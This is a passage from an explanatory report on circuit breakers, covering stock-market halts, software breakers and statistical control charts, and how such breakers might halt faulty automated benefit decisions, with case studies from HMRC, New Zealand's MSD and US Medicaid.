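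The exchanges then set much wider limits, which were not triggered during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. It never reached the 10% limit, and the rule did not allow a halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. anyway. Some shares briefly traded for one cent. An automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did stop trading for five seconds in a contract that tracks the S&P 500, and the contract's price steadied when trading resumed.

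### The rules today

The current rules compare the S&P 500, recalculated every second, with its previous close. If the index closed at 5,000, the limits are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. A fall to either of the first two limits stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes. Each can do so only once a day, and neither causes a halt from 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close. A fall to the lowest limit at any time of day closes the market until the next day.

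Since the flash crash, individual shares have had breakers too. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the SEC's guide for investors, describes a price band that moves with each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way. If the average is $100, nobody can buy or sell the share below $95 or above $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Because the average moves, a share can still lose far more than 5% in a day, but only in steps.

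Every halt has a set way to end. After a market-wide halt, the exchange that lists a share collects orders and matches them in an auction at a single price. Since October 2020, index futures, which are contracts on the future value of the index, have resumed trading five minutes before shares, giving investors a price to go by.

### March 2020 and January 2016

The 7% limit halted the US market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The table measures each fall from the previous day's close.

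| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | At the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The mechanism worked as designed. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds on each occasion, and shares in all the S&P 500 companies were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. But staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted futures by hand, about a minute late, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that came in after the halts began.

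It is harder to say whether the halts calmed anyone. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they appeared to, because price swings soon subsided to the level of other turbulent days that spring. But the index fell below the 7% mark again on all four days, and there is no way to observe the same mornings without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* addresses this problem by comparing changes across groups of shares. It finds that prices became more volatile immediately after reopening and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. It also finds that more people bought the shares that had fallen hardest, and its overall assessment of the halts is favourable.

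China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt when the main index moved 5% in either direction and an early close when it moved 7%. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January. The authorities suspended the rule from 8 January. After the first halt on each day, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. The American rules had the same flaw in 1997. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

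### The magnet effect

Critics argue that a circuit breaker can hasten the fall it is meant to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a pension fund has to raise cash today, and trading stops if the market falls 7%. The fund can wait for a better price while the market is down 3%, but at 6.5% waiting could mean that it cannot sell at all, so it sells immediately. Its sale pushes the index nearer to 7% and gives the next fund the same reason to hurry.

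Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of a market with and without a halt. In the model, investors dislike holding shares through a halt because they cannot respond to news. Sellers must therefore offer a lower price to persuade others to buy, and the discount grows as a halt becomes more likely. In this market, a breaker lowers prices overall, and volatility climbs steeply near the limit. Vereckey's article *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how they tested these predictions on S&P 500 futures trades from 2013 to 2020. As the index got closer to a limit, trading volume rose, volatility rose at an increasing rate, and large falls became more likely than large gains.

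That pattern fits the model, but it doesn't prove that the rule caused it. Alarming news would bring the market closer to the limit, and it would make trading more frantic even without a limit. In *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, Sifat and Mohamad (2020) criticize most research on the subject for lacking a comparison with trading without a limit. Their review lists 33 studies, of which 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. Of the 28 studies of shares, 19 found the effect, compared with 2 of the 5 studies of futures and commodities.

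Most of those studies concern limits on single shares, often in Asian markets where a share may not move more than about 10% in a day. On some exchanges people can keep trading at the limit price, so the fear of being locked in is weaker. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites a study of 439 Taiwanese shares that found a pull towards both the upper and the lower limit, but it reports no consensus among researchers. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that in China the pull of a share's own price ceiling grew sixfold, on one measure, when the whole market came within 3% of a halt. That result rests on a small group of shares.

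Other studies found that traders hold back near a limit. Sifat and Mohamad describe one by Brogaard and Roshak, which compared extreme price moves in the 2,000 largest US shares before and after single-share pauses began in 2010. Unlike most of the research, it had a control group of shares without limits. It suggested that well-informed traders avoided trading near the limit so as not to trip it. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, reported that traders also became less aggressive just before the American halts of March 2020. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short pauses on two large European exchanges, and Sifat and Mohamad count it among the papers that found no magnet effect.

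The March 2020 halts are poor evidence for or against a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had already fallen overnight as far as their own rules allowed. On 16 March the index crossed the limit in one second, which left no time for a rush. The market approached the limit gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours. The MWCB Working Group argued against a magnet effect because the index continued to fall after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to the limits, but the theory concerns what happens before a halt. The group's better evidence is 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching the limit. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy saw signs of a magnet effect in large price falls that seemed to accelerate towards the limit.

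A price limit probably does more harm than good if ordinary bad days can reach it and a slightly larger fall closes the market for a long time. The evidence against a wide limit with a short pause is much weaker. Chen told Vereckey that a tight limit "could backfire", especially in a volatile market such as China's, and that regulators should look for signs that trading has stopped working properly instead of relying on prices alone. The theoretical paper *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* likewise finds that a halt triggered by volatility has milder side effects than one triggered by a price.

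### The software version

Michael Nygard, an American software engineer, popularised circuit breakers in programming with his book *Release It!* (2007). He was addressing a problem in large systems, where many services call one another and one that stops answering can bring down the rest. A slow service is often worse than one that has failed completely, because requests to it pile up while they wait.

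Suppose a benefits agency's website sends 50 requests a second to a separate service that checks addresses. Each answer takes a tenth of a second, so about five requests are waiting at any moment, and the website can hold 100 at once. Then the address service stops answering, and each request waits 30 seconds before timing out. Within about two seconds, 100 requests are waiting and the website can't serve anyone else, including people who only want to read the opening hours.

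The agency can prevent this by setting each request to time out after one second and placing a circuit breaker between the two systems. The breaker is normally closed, meaning that it passes on every request, just as a closed electrical circuit lets current flow. It also counts failures. If the limit is five failures in a row, the breaker trips about a second after the address service stops answering.

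The breaker is now open, so it rejects every request immediately without contacting the address service. The website asks people to type their address for staff to check later. This protects the website and gives the address service a chance to recover, because a struggling service often cannot restart while thousands of requests are arriving.

After a preset time, say a minute, the breaker becomes half-open and lets one request through as a test. If the request succeeds, the breaker closes and normal service resumes. If it fails, the breaker opens for another minute. During an hour-long outage, the address service receives about 60 test requests instead of 180,000 ordinary ones.

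Without the half-open test, the agency would have to either wait for an engineer to reset the breaker by hand or reconnect everything when the minute was up. Reconnecting everything would send 50 requests a second to a service that might still be broken, or that had just restarted and could easily fail again. The half-open state puts one person's request at risk to find out whether the repair has worked. One success is weak evidence, though, because a service that still fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single test. It has only a 3% chance of passing five in a row, so engineers often require several successes.

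The breaker detects only that a service has failed to answer. If the address service replied promptly with the wrong addresses, every request would count as a success and the breaker would stay closed.

### Where the comparison with public decisions fails

When an agency makes a wrong decision, such as suspending the wrong family's benefit, its software usually records a completed task. HMRC's computers would have registered an outage at the Home Office, but they had no way to detect that a family in the travel records had never boarded its flight.

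A market has a signal that its users can see at once, because anyone can read a share price. An agency learns that a decision was wrong only when someone complains, appeals or re-examines the case. Suppose the invented agency, with 5,000 suspensions a week and 30% of them wrong, gives people four weeks to reply. It will have issued 6,000 wrong ones before the first full set of replies arrives, and even a breaker that acts instantly on those replies can't prevent them. A cap would reduce that number, which is a reason to use the two devices together. (Some signals arrive sooner than replies, but they are less direct.)

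A market halt also stops buyers and sellers alike. It hurts people who urgently need to sell, but the rule itself favours neither side. If an agency stopped all benefit payments while it looked into a fault, nearly the whole cost would fall on claimants, many of whom have no savings. If it stopped only benefit suspensions, the cost would fall on public funds, since some ineligible people would be paid for longer. Unlike an exchange, an agency therefore has to decide which action to halt.

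The rule for reopening doesn't transfer either. Fifteen minutes may be enough for investors to read the news and find cash, but a pause of any length won't fix a faulty data source. After Robodebt's pause in early 2017, the department went back to unlawful averaging, which shows what can happen when an agency has no test for restarting. An agency can also leave a useful process switched off because no one wants to sign the order to restart it.

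A false alarm is also much more disruptive for an agency than for a stock exchange or the address service. The exchanges lose a quarter of an hour, and the address service's users have to type a few lines. An agency that stops its reviews for a month delays a month's work and the savings that go with it. After one or two false alarms, managers will want to raise the limit or switch the breaker off.

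The magnet effect also takes a different form, because managers can speed up a campaign but claimants can't speed up a wrongful suspension. If a breaker trips when reviewers find 20% of decisions wrong and the latest figure is 19%, a manager with a savings target has a reason to send next month's letters today. The manager could also press reviewers to pass doubtful cases, as some American states did with their food benefit reviews. A weekly cap blocks the early letters, and independent reviewers are harder to pressure.

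### What still works

The most useful feature of a circuit breaker is that people set its limit before a crisis. Like a cap, a breaker would have spared HMRC's officials from having to argue for a slowdown in the middle of the campaign. It would also have left them free to look for the cause, just as a trading pause gives investors time to do.

A breaker can also cover only part of a system. The price bands stop trading in one share while the rest of the market stays open, and the software breaker cuts off one service while the website keeps running. If HMRC had set a separate breaker for each region, the high share of eligible families in Northern Ireland would have stopped new enquiries only there. A false alarm from a narrow breaker does less damage, but each group needs enough reviewed cases to give a reliable reading.

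US data systems rehearse a market-wide halt four times a year, and the MWCB Working Group wanted more trading firms to take part and to confirm that they could receive the messages and resume afterwards. An agency could test its own breaker regularly by feeding it a month of invented bad results and checking that no letters are sent. Otherwise it may discover during a real fault that the contractor who prints the letters never receives the order to stop.

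The half-open test suits an agency better than restarting after a fixed pause, as exchanges do. The agency would repair the suspected fault, issue a small batch of decisions and check every one before issuing more. HMRC's cautious restart in March 2026 was close to this, although officials rather than a preset rule decided when to expand. If 10% of decisions were still wrong, a batch of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of containing at least one wrong decision. The agency would have to keep its volume low until the people in the batch had replied.

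## Choosing the signal that halts a stream of decisions

An agency's circuit breaker needs a limit that separates a real change from an ordinary bad week, whatever signal it uses. Factories faced the same problem a century ago. If an inspector found 12 faulty parts on Monday and 17 on Tuesday, the machine might have slipped out of adjustment, or the difference might have been chance.

### Ordinary variation and real change

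Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the American telephone manufacturer Western Electric, proposed a solution in 1924. Every process varies a little for many small reasons that nobody can trace individually. Shewhart called these chance causes and distinguished them from assignable causes, such as a worn tool, which someone can find and remove. Managers who mistake chance variation for a fault may adjust a machine that was working properly and make its output worse, while those who make the opposite mistake let a fault continue.

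Shewhart's control chart plots a reading at regular intervals and marks the average, with a limit on either side. The limits normally lie three standard deviations from the average, the standard deviation being the typical distance that chance alone moves a reading. Using such charts to run a process is called statistical process control. When the reading is a share, such as the share of decisions that reviewers find wrong, the proportion chart sets the limits:

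limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the usual share and *n* is the number of cases behind the reading.

Suppose an agency re-examines 200 random decisions a week and usually finds 5% of them wrong. One standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200), or 1.5 percentage points, so an upper limit three standard deviations above the usual rate is 9.6%. The breaker therefore trips when reviewers find at least 20 wrong decisions in a week, compared with the usual 10. If a faulty data source makes 30% of decisions wrong, the breaker will almost certainly trip in the first week. If the error rate rises only to 8%, the chance of a trip is 18% a week, and the breaker takes between five and six weeks to trip on average.

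The limit also determines how often the breaker trips for no reason:

average time between false alarms = 1 ÷ chance of a false alarm per reading

If the error rate stays at 5%, the chance of finding 20 or more wrong decisions in a sample of 200 is about 0.27%, so a false alarm would occur roughly every seven years. Limits set at two standard deviations would give the agency one about every 42 weeks. If each of 12 regions had its own breaker, with its own sample of 200 and limits at three standard deviations, a false alarm would occur in one region or another about every seven months.

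### Small changes and constant checking

A proportion chart judges each week alone, so it is slow to find a small, lasting rise. The cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the excess from week to week. For the same agency, it could keep this score:

new score = last week's score + wrong decisions found − 13, or zero if the result is negative

Thirteen is halfway between the 10 wrong decisions the agency expects and the 16 it would find at an error rate of 8%. In normal weeks the score keeps falling back to zero. If reviewers find 16 wrong decisions every week, it rises to 3, then 6, then 9. A breaker that trips at 9 would take about three and a half weeks on average to detect a rise to 8%, and would give slightly fewer false alarms than the proportion chart.

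Managers often want to pool all the reviews so far and test them again every week. An ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and the chance of at least one rises to about a third after 50 weekly tests. Abraham Wald, a statistician working for the US military in the Second World War, developed tests that inspectors could apply after every item.

One such test keeps a running score. To test whether the error rate is above 5%, the agency starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 3 for each wrong decision that reviewers find and by 0.895 for each correct one. At a true error rate of 5%, these multipliers average out to 1, so the score does not tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks it. If 30% of decisions are wrong, the score reaches 20 after about 14 reviews.

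The breaker trips that quickly only if the fault is there from the start. After 1,000 reviews at a 5% error rate, the score will have fallen so far that a new fault of the same size would take about 200 more reviews to trip it. The cumulative-sum chart avoids this delay because its score never falls below zero, but this also means it will eventually give a false alarm.

Statisticians have adapted these tests for machine-learning models in use. *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) argues that an alarm should ignore changes in the incoming data that do little harm. Its method checks whether the model's errors have risen by more than a tolerable amount, and it allows constant checking without extra false alarms. It also works when the right answers arrive late and in batches, as an agency's reviews do, but an agency still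 needs people to re-examine decisions and supply those answers.

### HMRC's telephone calls

HMRC did not measure claimants' experience of its Child Benefit campaign, but it did count their calls. Dividing the calls by the number of open enquiries removes much of the effect of the campaign's growth, and the National Audit Office published weekly figures for both.

The baseline is the six weeks from 11 August to 15 September 2025. It leaves out the campaign's first two weeks, when few claimants had time to respond. HMRC handled 621 calls, and the open enquiries, counted once for each week they stayed open, came to 9,630. The average was therefore 6.4 calls a week per 100 open enquiries. The limits in the table come from the proportion formula.

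| Week beginning (2025) | Calls | Open enquiries | Calls per 100 enquiries | Limits | Outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 85 | 871 | 9.8 | 4.0–8.9 | Above |
| 18 August | 102 | 1,107 | 9.2 | 4.2–8.7 | Above |
| 25 August | 87 | 1,325 | 6.6 | 4.4–8.5 | No |
| 1 September | 74 | 1,534 | 4.8 | 4.6–8.3 | No |
| 8 September | 141 | 1,755 | 8.0 | 4.7–8.2 | No |
| 15 September | 132 | 3,038 | 4.3 | 5.1–7.8 | Below |
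| 22 September | 403 | 5,252 | 7.7 | 5.4–7.5 | Just above |
| 29 September | 1,131 | 8,668 | 13.0 | 5.7–7.2 | Above |
| 6 October | 1,486 | 12,507 | 11.9 | 5.8–7.1 | Above |
| 13 October | 2,156 | 16,850 | 12.8 | 5.9–7.0 | Above |
| 20 October | 2,798 | 21,769 | 12.9 | 5.9–6.9 | Above |
| 27 October | 3,205 | 20,004 | 16.0 | 5.9–7.0 | Above |

The reading for the week of 29 September was far above its limit. HMRC could have had that reading on Monday 6 October, more than a week before it recognised the problem. A breaker that stopped new enquiries that day would have prevented about 14,200 of the 23,794 suspensions.

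However, three of the six baseline weeks on the same chart also fall outside the limits. A breaker with these limits would have tripped in August, when the campaign was small, and managers would probably have switched it off before it was useful.

The formula fits these calls badly because it assumes that each enquiry has the same chance of producing one call, independently of the others. But one worried claimant may call four times, the same enquiry stays open for weeks, and a batch of letters can bring a wave of calls. The limits also narrow as the number of enquiries grows. By 20 October they allowed only half a call per 100 either side of the average, so a public holiday might have tripped the breaker.

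An individuals chart uses the swings that actually occurred between one week and the next:

upper limit = average reading + 2.66 × average change between consecutive readings

Multiplying the average change between readings by 2.66 gives an estimate of three standard deviations. The six baseline readings average 7.12 and the average change between them is 2.37, so the upper limit is 7.12 + 2.66 × 2.37 = 13.4. All the baseline weeks now fall inside the limits, but so does the week of 29 September, at 13.0.

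This chart trips only in the week of 27 October, when HMRC was already stopping new enquiries. Even that trip is suspect, because HMRC had begun letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, which gave them a new reason to call. A week later the ratio rose to 18.7, although calls had fallen to 2,803, because HMRC was closing enquiries faster than calls were declining.

Six readings are also too few to set a limit precisely. Centring the chart on the pooled average of 6.4, which gives busier weeks more weight, lowers the limit to 12.7. The chart then trips in the week of 29 September, four weeks earlier.

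A compromise is to add a warning line at two standard deviations, which is 11.3 here, and to halt when two of three consecutive readings pass it. Western Electric later recommended a rule of this kind. The rule here would have triggered a halt on 13 October, close to when HMRC noticed the problem itself. An automatic halt that day would still have prevented about 10,200 suspensions, because HMRC kept opening enquiries until the end of the month.

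### A baseline that contains the fault

The campaign lacked the early payroll check from its first day, so a baseline drawn from August already includes the resulting wrongful suspensions. A chart using that baseline can show only whether things later got worse.

The rise in late September may not even show that. If claimants are most likely to call soon after their letter arrives, a fast-growing campaign will have a rising ratio of calls to open enquiries even if the process stays the same, because more of its open cases are new. The ratio of calls to enquiries opened in the previous two weeks stayed at 13 or 14 per 100 for the four weeks up to the week of 1 September. It jumped to 30 in the week of 8 September and then stayed between 24 and 33 until the end of October.

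On this measure the change came a week before the expansion, about when the first claimants reached their one-month deadline, and 29 September was not unusual. Someone who picks the measure afterwards can make a chart trip on almost any date, so an agency has to choose the measure before the campaign starts.

The limit can also come from outside the campaign. Engineers calculate control limits from a process's own past, but base specification limits on what it ought to produce. In HMRC's pilot, 39% of the people whose payments it suspended proved eligible. For a random 100 enquiries, that rate gives an upper limit of about 53% eligible. If August's enquiries resembled the campaign as a whole, where 59% proved eligible, a quick telephone check of 100 would have had a nearly nine in ten chance of exceeding the limit. The comparison is rough because HMRC accepted weaker evidence of eligibility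 in the campaign than in the pilot.

### Delay and bias in the possible signals

| Signal | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in input data | Before any decision | Harmless changes trip it, and a faulty rule does not |
| Rate of adverse actions | The same day | Counts decisions without showing whether they are right |
| Calls | Days or weeks | Depends on who calls and how many calls staff can answer |
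| Complaints and appeals | Weeks or months | Leaves out most people who give up |
| Sampled error rate | As soon as reviewers finish, often weeks | Costs staff time and misses errors that the reviewers share |

Input data would give the earliest warning, if the agency watched the right feature. For the pilot, the Home Office searched the previous 12 months of travel. For the wider campaign it searched five years, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the campaign had begun. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC missed the change because the Home Office matched about the same share of claimants as before. A check on the dates would have caught it in the first file, because the pilot's settings excluded any absence that ended more than a year earlier. Some of the records concerned children born after their parent had supposedly left the country.

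Lenders often measure changes in their applicants with the population stability index. They divide applicants into groups and add up this quantity for every group:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the share of claimants with irregular earnings doubles from 10% to 20%. The index is 0.1 × ln(2) + (−0.1) × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) = 0.08, which a common rule of thumb treats as stable because it is below 0.1. But if 20% of decisions about these claimants are wrong, compared with 2% of decisions about others, the overall error rate rises from 3.8% to 5.6%. A move from paper to online forms could push the index far above 0.1 without causing any more errors.

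The rate of adverse actions is available just as quickly, and it is more useful as a share of the cases considered. In the pilot, HMRC suspended payments for 86% of the people whose records the Home Office returned. If it had dropped the payroll check and kept the others, the figure would have been 98%. For the 220 or so cases in the campaign's first week, a limit based on the pilot would have been about 93%, so a breaker would have tripped at once. The alert would only have revealed a change that a workshop had chosen in May, but it would have reached someone who had not been there.

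HMRC's figures count only the calls that staff handled, so the number levels off when every line is busy, however many people are trying to get through. An agency can also reduce the number of calls it receives by making its telephone number hard to find, as happened under Robodebt.

Complaints failed as a signal at HMRC partly because it looked at the total for Child Benefit, which it told the National Audit Office had not increased. On a control chart for counts, the upper limit is the average plus three times its square root. If a benefit normally attracts 1,000 complaints a week, the limit is about 1,095, so 60 more from one campaign would not reach it. If the agency counts the campaign's complaints separately and expects 10 a week, the limit is about 19, and the same 60 trip the breaker.

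The sampled error rate is the only one of these signals that measures wrong decisions directly, so it is the best trigger for a full halt. The quicker signals better suit a milder response. When calls or input data pass their limits, the agency can freeze the volume of decisions at its current level and draw an extra sample. A false alarm then takes up a few days of reviewers' time.

### New Zealand's winter energy payments

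New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) began mandatory yearly reviews in March 2026. It plans to check about 330,000 people a year and suspends their assistance if they don't reply in time. The reviews cover extra payments such as the Disability Allowance, which some pensioners receive. Pensioners also get the Winter Energy Payment automatically and without a means test, but the law behind the reviews didn't exempt it, so those who missed a review lost it too. The ministry never intended this, according to MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026).

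The payments began on 28 April. On 30 April a member of staff asked why a payment had stopped, according to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*, a critical account of the review. Staff, clients and MPs' offices asked more questions over the next three months and were usually told that the system was working as the legislation intended. The ministry handled each query as an individual case, and its senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August, 15 weeks after the first query.

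The minister said she heard of the error on Thursday 13 August and that the ministry had resolved it by Saturday morning, about two days later, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Louise Upston refuses to apologise after benefits wrongly suspended*.

The ministry first counted 14,862 people affected between 1 May and 7 August, according to the Otago Daily Times' *‘Unacceptable’: Thousands of pensioners miss out on Winter Energy Payment*. Its review found two more groups and raised the total to 16,270. The Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* gives 16,720, but the newspaper seems to have swapped two digits, since the ministry's statement and Waatea News both give 16,270.

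A chart of sampled error rates would have shown no problem if reviewers had checked the suspensions against the law, because the suspensions were legal. A chart based on the first weeks of energy payments would have included the fault in its baseline. The most direct signal was the number of pensioners who lost the payment because of a missed review. The first count works out at about 1,050 a week, and the ministry wanted zero. If a breaker had tripped after one week and the repair had again taken two days, fewer than 1,500 people would have lost money.

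But someone would have had to write down that the number should be zero. According to Waatea News, nobody at the ministry had obtained an explicit decision that pensioners should keep the payment during a review. The oversight that left the exemption out of the law would probably also have kept anyone from specifying zero.

A comparison with the previous winter would not have depended on that decision. The yearly reviews did not exist in 2025, so the number of pensioners losing the energy payment each week should have jumped in May 2026 whatever anyone had intended. Counting queries would also have helped, provided the count included those that staff had answered correctly under the law, because several people asking why the same payment has stopped is a reason to look at the policy.

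The reviews also produced a backlog. The ministry had forecast that about a third of the people who replied would report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did. More people than expected used paper forms, and a fault in the ministry's email alerts added to the work. Staff could not keep up, and some people who had replied still had their payments suspended.

If the forecast rate is one-third, the proportion formula gives an upper limit of 47.5% for the first 100 replies. With a true rate of 80%, the rate among those replies would almost certainly have exceeded that limit. The ministry had completed about 137,000 reviews by 10 September, or roughly 5,000 a week, so 100 replies would have taken only a few days to arrive. The ministry could then have sent fewer review letters until it had more staff.

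Instead, it cleared the backlog in mid-August. The delays had affected 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 receiving supplementary payments, with some people in both groups. MSD had no quick way to count them, and its staff went through 51,000 files one by one. The review recommends monitoring complaints and system problems more closely after a launch, and having the assumptions behind major changes independently challenged before the changes go live.

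## What a halt should stop: adverse actions or payments

An agency that halts a faulty system has to choose between freezing adverse actions, so that benefits continue while staff look for the fault, and freezing payments until staff have checked the claims.

Engineers make a similar choice when they decide which state a machine should enter if it loses power or control, called its fail-safe state. An electromagnetic lock on a fire exit opens when the power fails, while a bank vault stays locked. A faulty railway signal should show red, because a stationary train is usually safe. Stopping is not safe for an aircraft in flight, and stopping payments is not safe for a family that lives on its benefit from week to week.

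When an agency switches off the software, the program's rules determine whether payments continue. A benefit with no end date continues until someone stops it, but one that people must renew ends if nothing happens. An agency that shuts down a faulty renewal system without also pausing terminations will therefore cut off more people. A care company gets paid only after someone approves its claim, so shutting down the claims system stops its payments.

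### Comparing the two errors

| | Paying someone ineligible | Not paying someone eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the first loss | The public budget | The person or family |
| How fast it hurts | Slowly, spread over all taxpayers | Within days, when rent or food is due |
| Who is likely to report it | Hardly anyone outside the agency | The person affected, if they can get through |
| How the agency can repair it | By recovering the money, which often fails | By back pay, which cannot undo an eviction or a missed treatment |

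An agency that wrongly freezes payments will soon hear from the people it stopped paying. If it freezes adverse actions instead, the ineligible people it still pays have no reason to complain, so it needs to check a random sample of cases to learn how much the halt is costing.

Suppose an agency's software proposes ending benefits of £600 a month for 10,000 people, and 30% of the proposals are wrong. Finding the fault takes two months. If the agency freezes the terminations, it pays 7,000 ineligible people £8.4 million. It later recovers a quarter of that, losing £6.3 million. If it withholds all 10,000 payments instead, 3,000 eligible people go without £3.6 million. The agency repays them in full once it has found the fault, so almost no cost appears in its accounts.

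The accounts leave out what two months without the money does to a family. The two choices do equal harm if each missed payment causes £1,050 of harm, because 3,000 × 2 × £1,050 = £6.3 million. In general, withholding payments does less harm only if the ineligible share of the group is above this threshold:

threshold = harm per missed payment ÷ (harm per missed payment + unrecovered loss per wrong payment)

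The unrecovered loss here is £450, three-quarters of £600.

| Harm from one missed payment of £600, later repaid | Ineligible share above which withholding does less harm |
|---|---|
| £200 | 31% |
| £600 | 57% |
| £1,050 | 70% |
| £1,800 | 80% |

Nobody can measure this harm precisely, but it is clearly smaller for a family with savings. HMRC suspended Child Benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry, and by April 2026 it had found 38% of the families ineligible. By the proportions in the table, suspending payments at that point was defensible only for families who could easily wait for the money.

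### Goldberg and Mathews

American courts have weighed the same two errors. In the late 1960s, New York City residents sued because officials could end their welfare payments without notice or a hearing. The city then adopted a procedure that gave people seven days to request a review by a senior official and submit a written statement. They could argue their case in person before an independent hearing officer only after the payments had stopped, and they received back pay if they won.

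In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York City had to offer a hearing before cutting off a person's welfare. The Court reasoned that stopping payments during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The hearing could be informal, but the person had to be able to speak, question witnesses and face an impartial decision-maker. The Court accepted that the state probably could not recover money it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. Justice Hugo Black dissented because the government would have to keep paying money that it "does not owe, never has owed, and never could owe".

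Six years later the Court reached the opposite result for Social Security disability benefits, which depend on a worker's past earnings and not on financial need. The US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out three factors to weigh:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of further safeguards;
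3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The Supreme Court thought that a disabled worker probably needed the money less than a welfare recipient did, and might qualify for welfare if the benefit stopped. It also thought written medical reports were a more reliable basis for a decision than the disputed facts in many welfare cases. The Court expected nearly everyone to ask for a hearing if benefits continued until then, and warned that the cost "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving". It relied on back pay to make up for mistakes, but according to Justice William Brennan's dissent, the Eldridge family had already lost its home to foreclosure.

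The two sides in the case also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. People won 58.6% of appeals at one stage, but the reversal rate was only 3.3% on the broadest measure. Neither figure gives the true error rate, because the 3.3% treats every decision that wasn't appealed as correct, and some reversals rested on new evidence. An average error rate is also a poor guide when software makes the decisions, because a faulty data source can raise the risk of error from, say, 3% to 30% in a week while the written procedure stays the same. An agency that usually passes the three-factor test could therefore fail it during a fault.

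Federal rules for Medicaid, the American public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, apply Goldberg's answer to individuals. States run Medicaid with federal money and must normally give ten days' notice before they end or reduce a service. If the person requests a hearing before the change takes effect, the state must usually continue the service until the hearing is decided, according to the eCFR's *Maintaining services*. Lawyers call this "aid paid pending", according to Perkins, writing for the National Health Law Program. If the state wins, it may try to recover the cost of the continued service, according to the rule's text on FindLaw.

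The rule works like a circuit breaker that each person has to trip themselves, so it doesn't help someone who never opens the letter. The state can also end the service before the decision, after telling the person in writing, if the hearing establishes that the only dispute is about law or policy. Someone challenging an unlawful rule could therefore lose the protection, although that kind of fault may affect the most people.

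### The Medicaid pause of 2023

States kept nearly everyone enrolled in Medicaid during the Covid-19 pandemic and began ending coverage again in spring 2023. Federal rules require them to try an automatic renewal first, using data they already hold, such as wage records. On 30 August, CMS (2023), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, warned that it believed several states had programmed this step wrongly. Their software tested whole families together, although family members can have different eligibility limits.

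For example, a mother might earn too much for adult coverage but little enough for her children to qualify. The software could not renew her coverage, so it sent the family a form. If the family did not return the form, the children lost their insurance too, even though the state's data showed they were eligible.

CMS ordered every state to check for the fault. Three weeks later, 30 states had reported having it, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). CMS required those states to pause procedural terminations (those for missing paperwork) for the people affected unless they could ensure that the fault would not remove anyone eligible. It expected nearly 500,000 people to regain coverage. At least 7.1 million people had lost Medicaid by then, according to Healthcare Finance News, so the fault accounted for about 7% of those losses.

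States could still end coverage for people they had found ineligible, which limited the cost of the pause. But they had to keep covering some people who would have been found ineligible if they had returned the form. Restored coverage could pay for past treatment, but it could not undo a family's delay in getting a child treated.

The pause also depended on states' own reports. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023) pointed out that Texas and Florida had told CMS they tested each person's eligibility individually. Texas was barely renewing anyone automatically and had already ended coverage for between 500,000 and 750,000 children. Because CMS had defined the trigger as one programming error, a state with a worse problem could fall outside the halt.

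### Minnesota's payment freeze

In October 2025, Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, announced that Optum, a health services company, would check claims for 14 Medicaid services before the state paid them. The state considered these services, which included home care and autism therapy, at high risk of fraud. In *Prepayment Review November 2025 roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for providers, the Minnesota Department of Human Services said it aimed to review claims within 30 days but could take up to 90.

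*DHS abruptly delayed all payments to providers of 14 Medicaid services* (Minnesota Reformer, 2026) reports that providers had understood payment would be delayed only for suspicious claims. On 30 December, Minnesota's Department of Human Services suspended all payments for the 14 services, though many providers relied on being paid every two weeks. It resumed payments in mid-January, but about 40% of the December claims had missed a deadline that nobody had told providers about.

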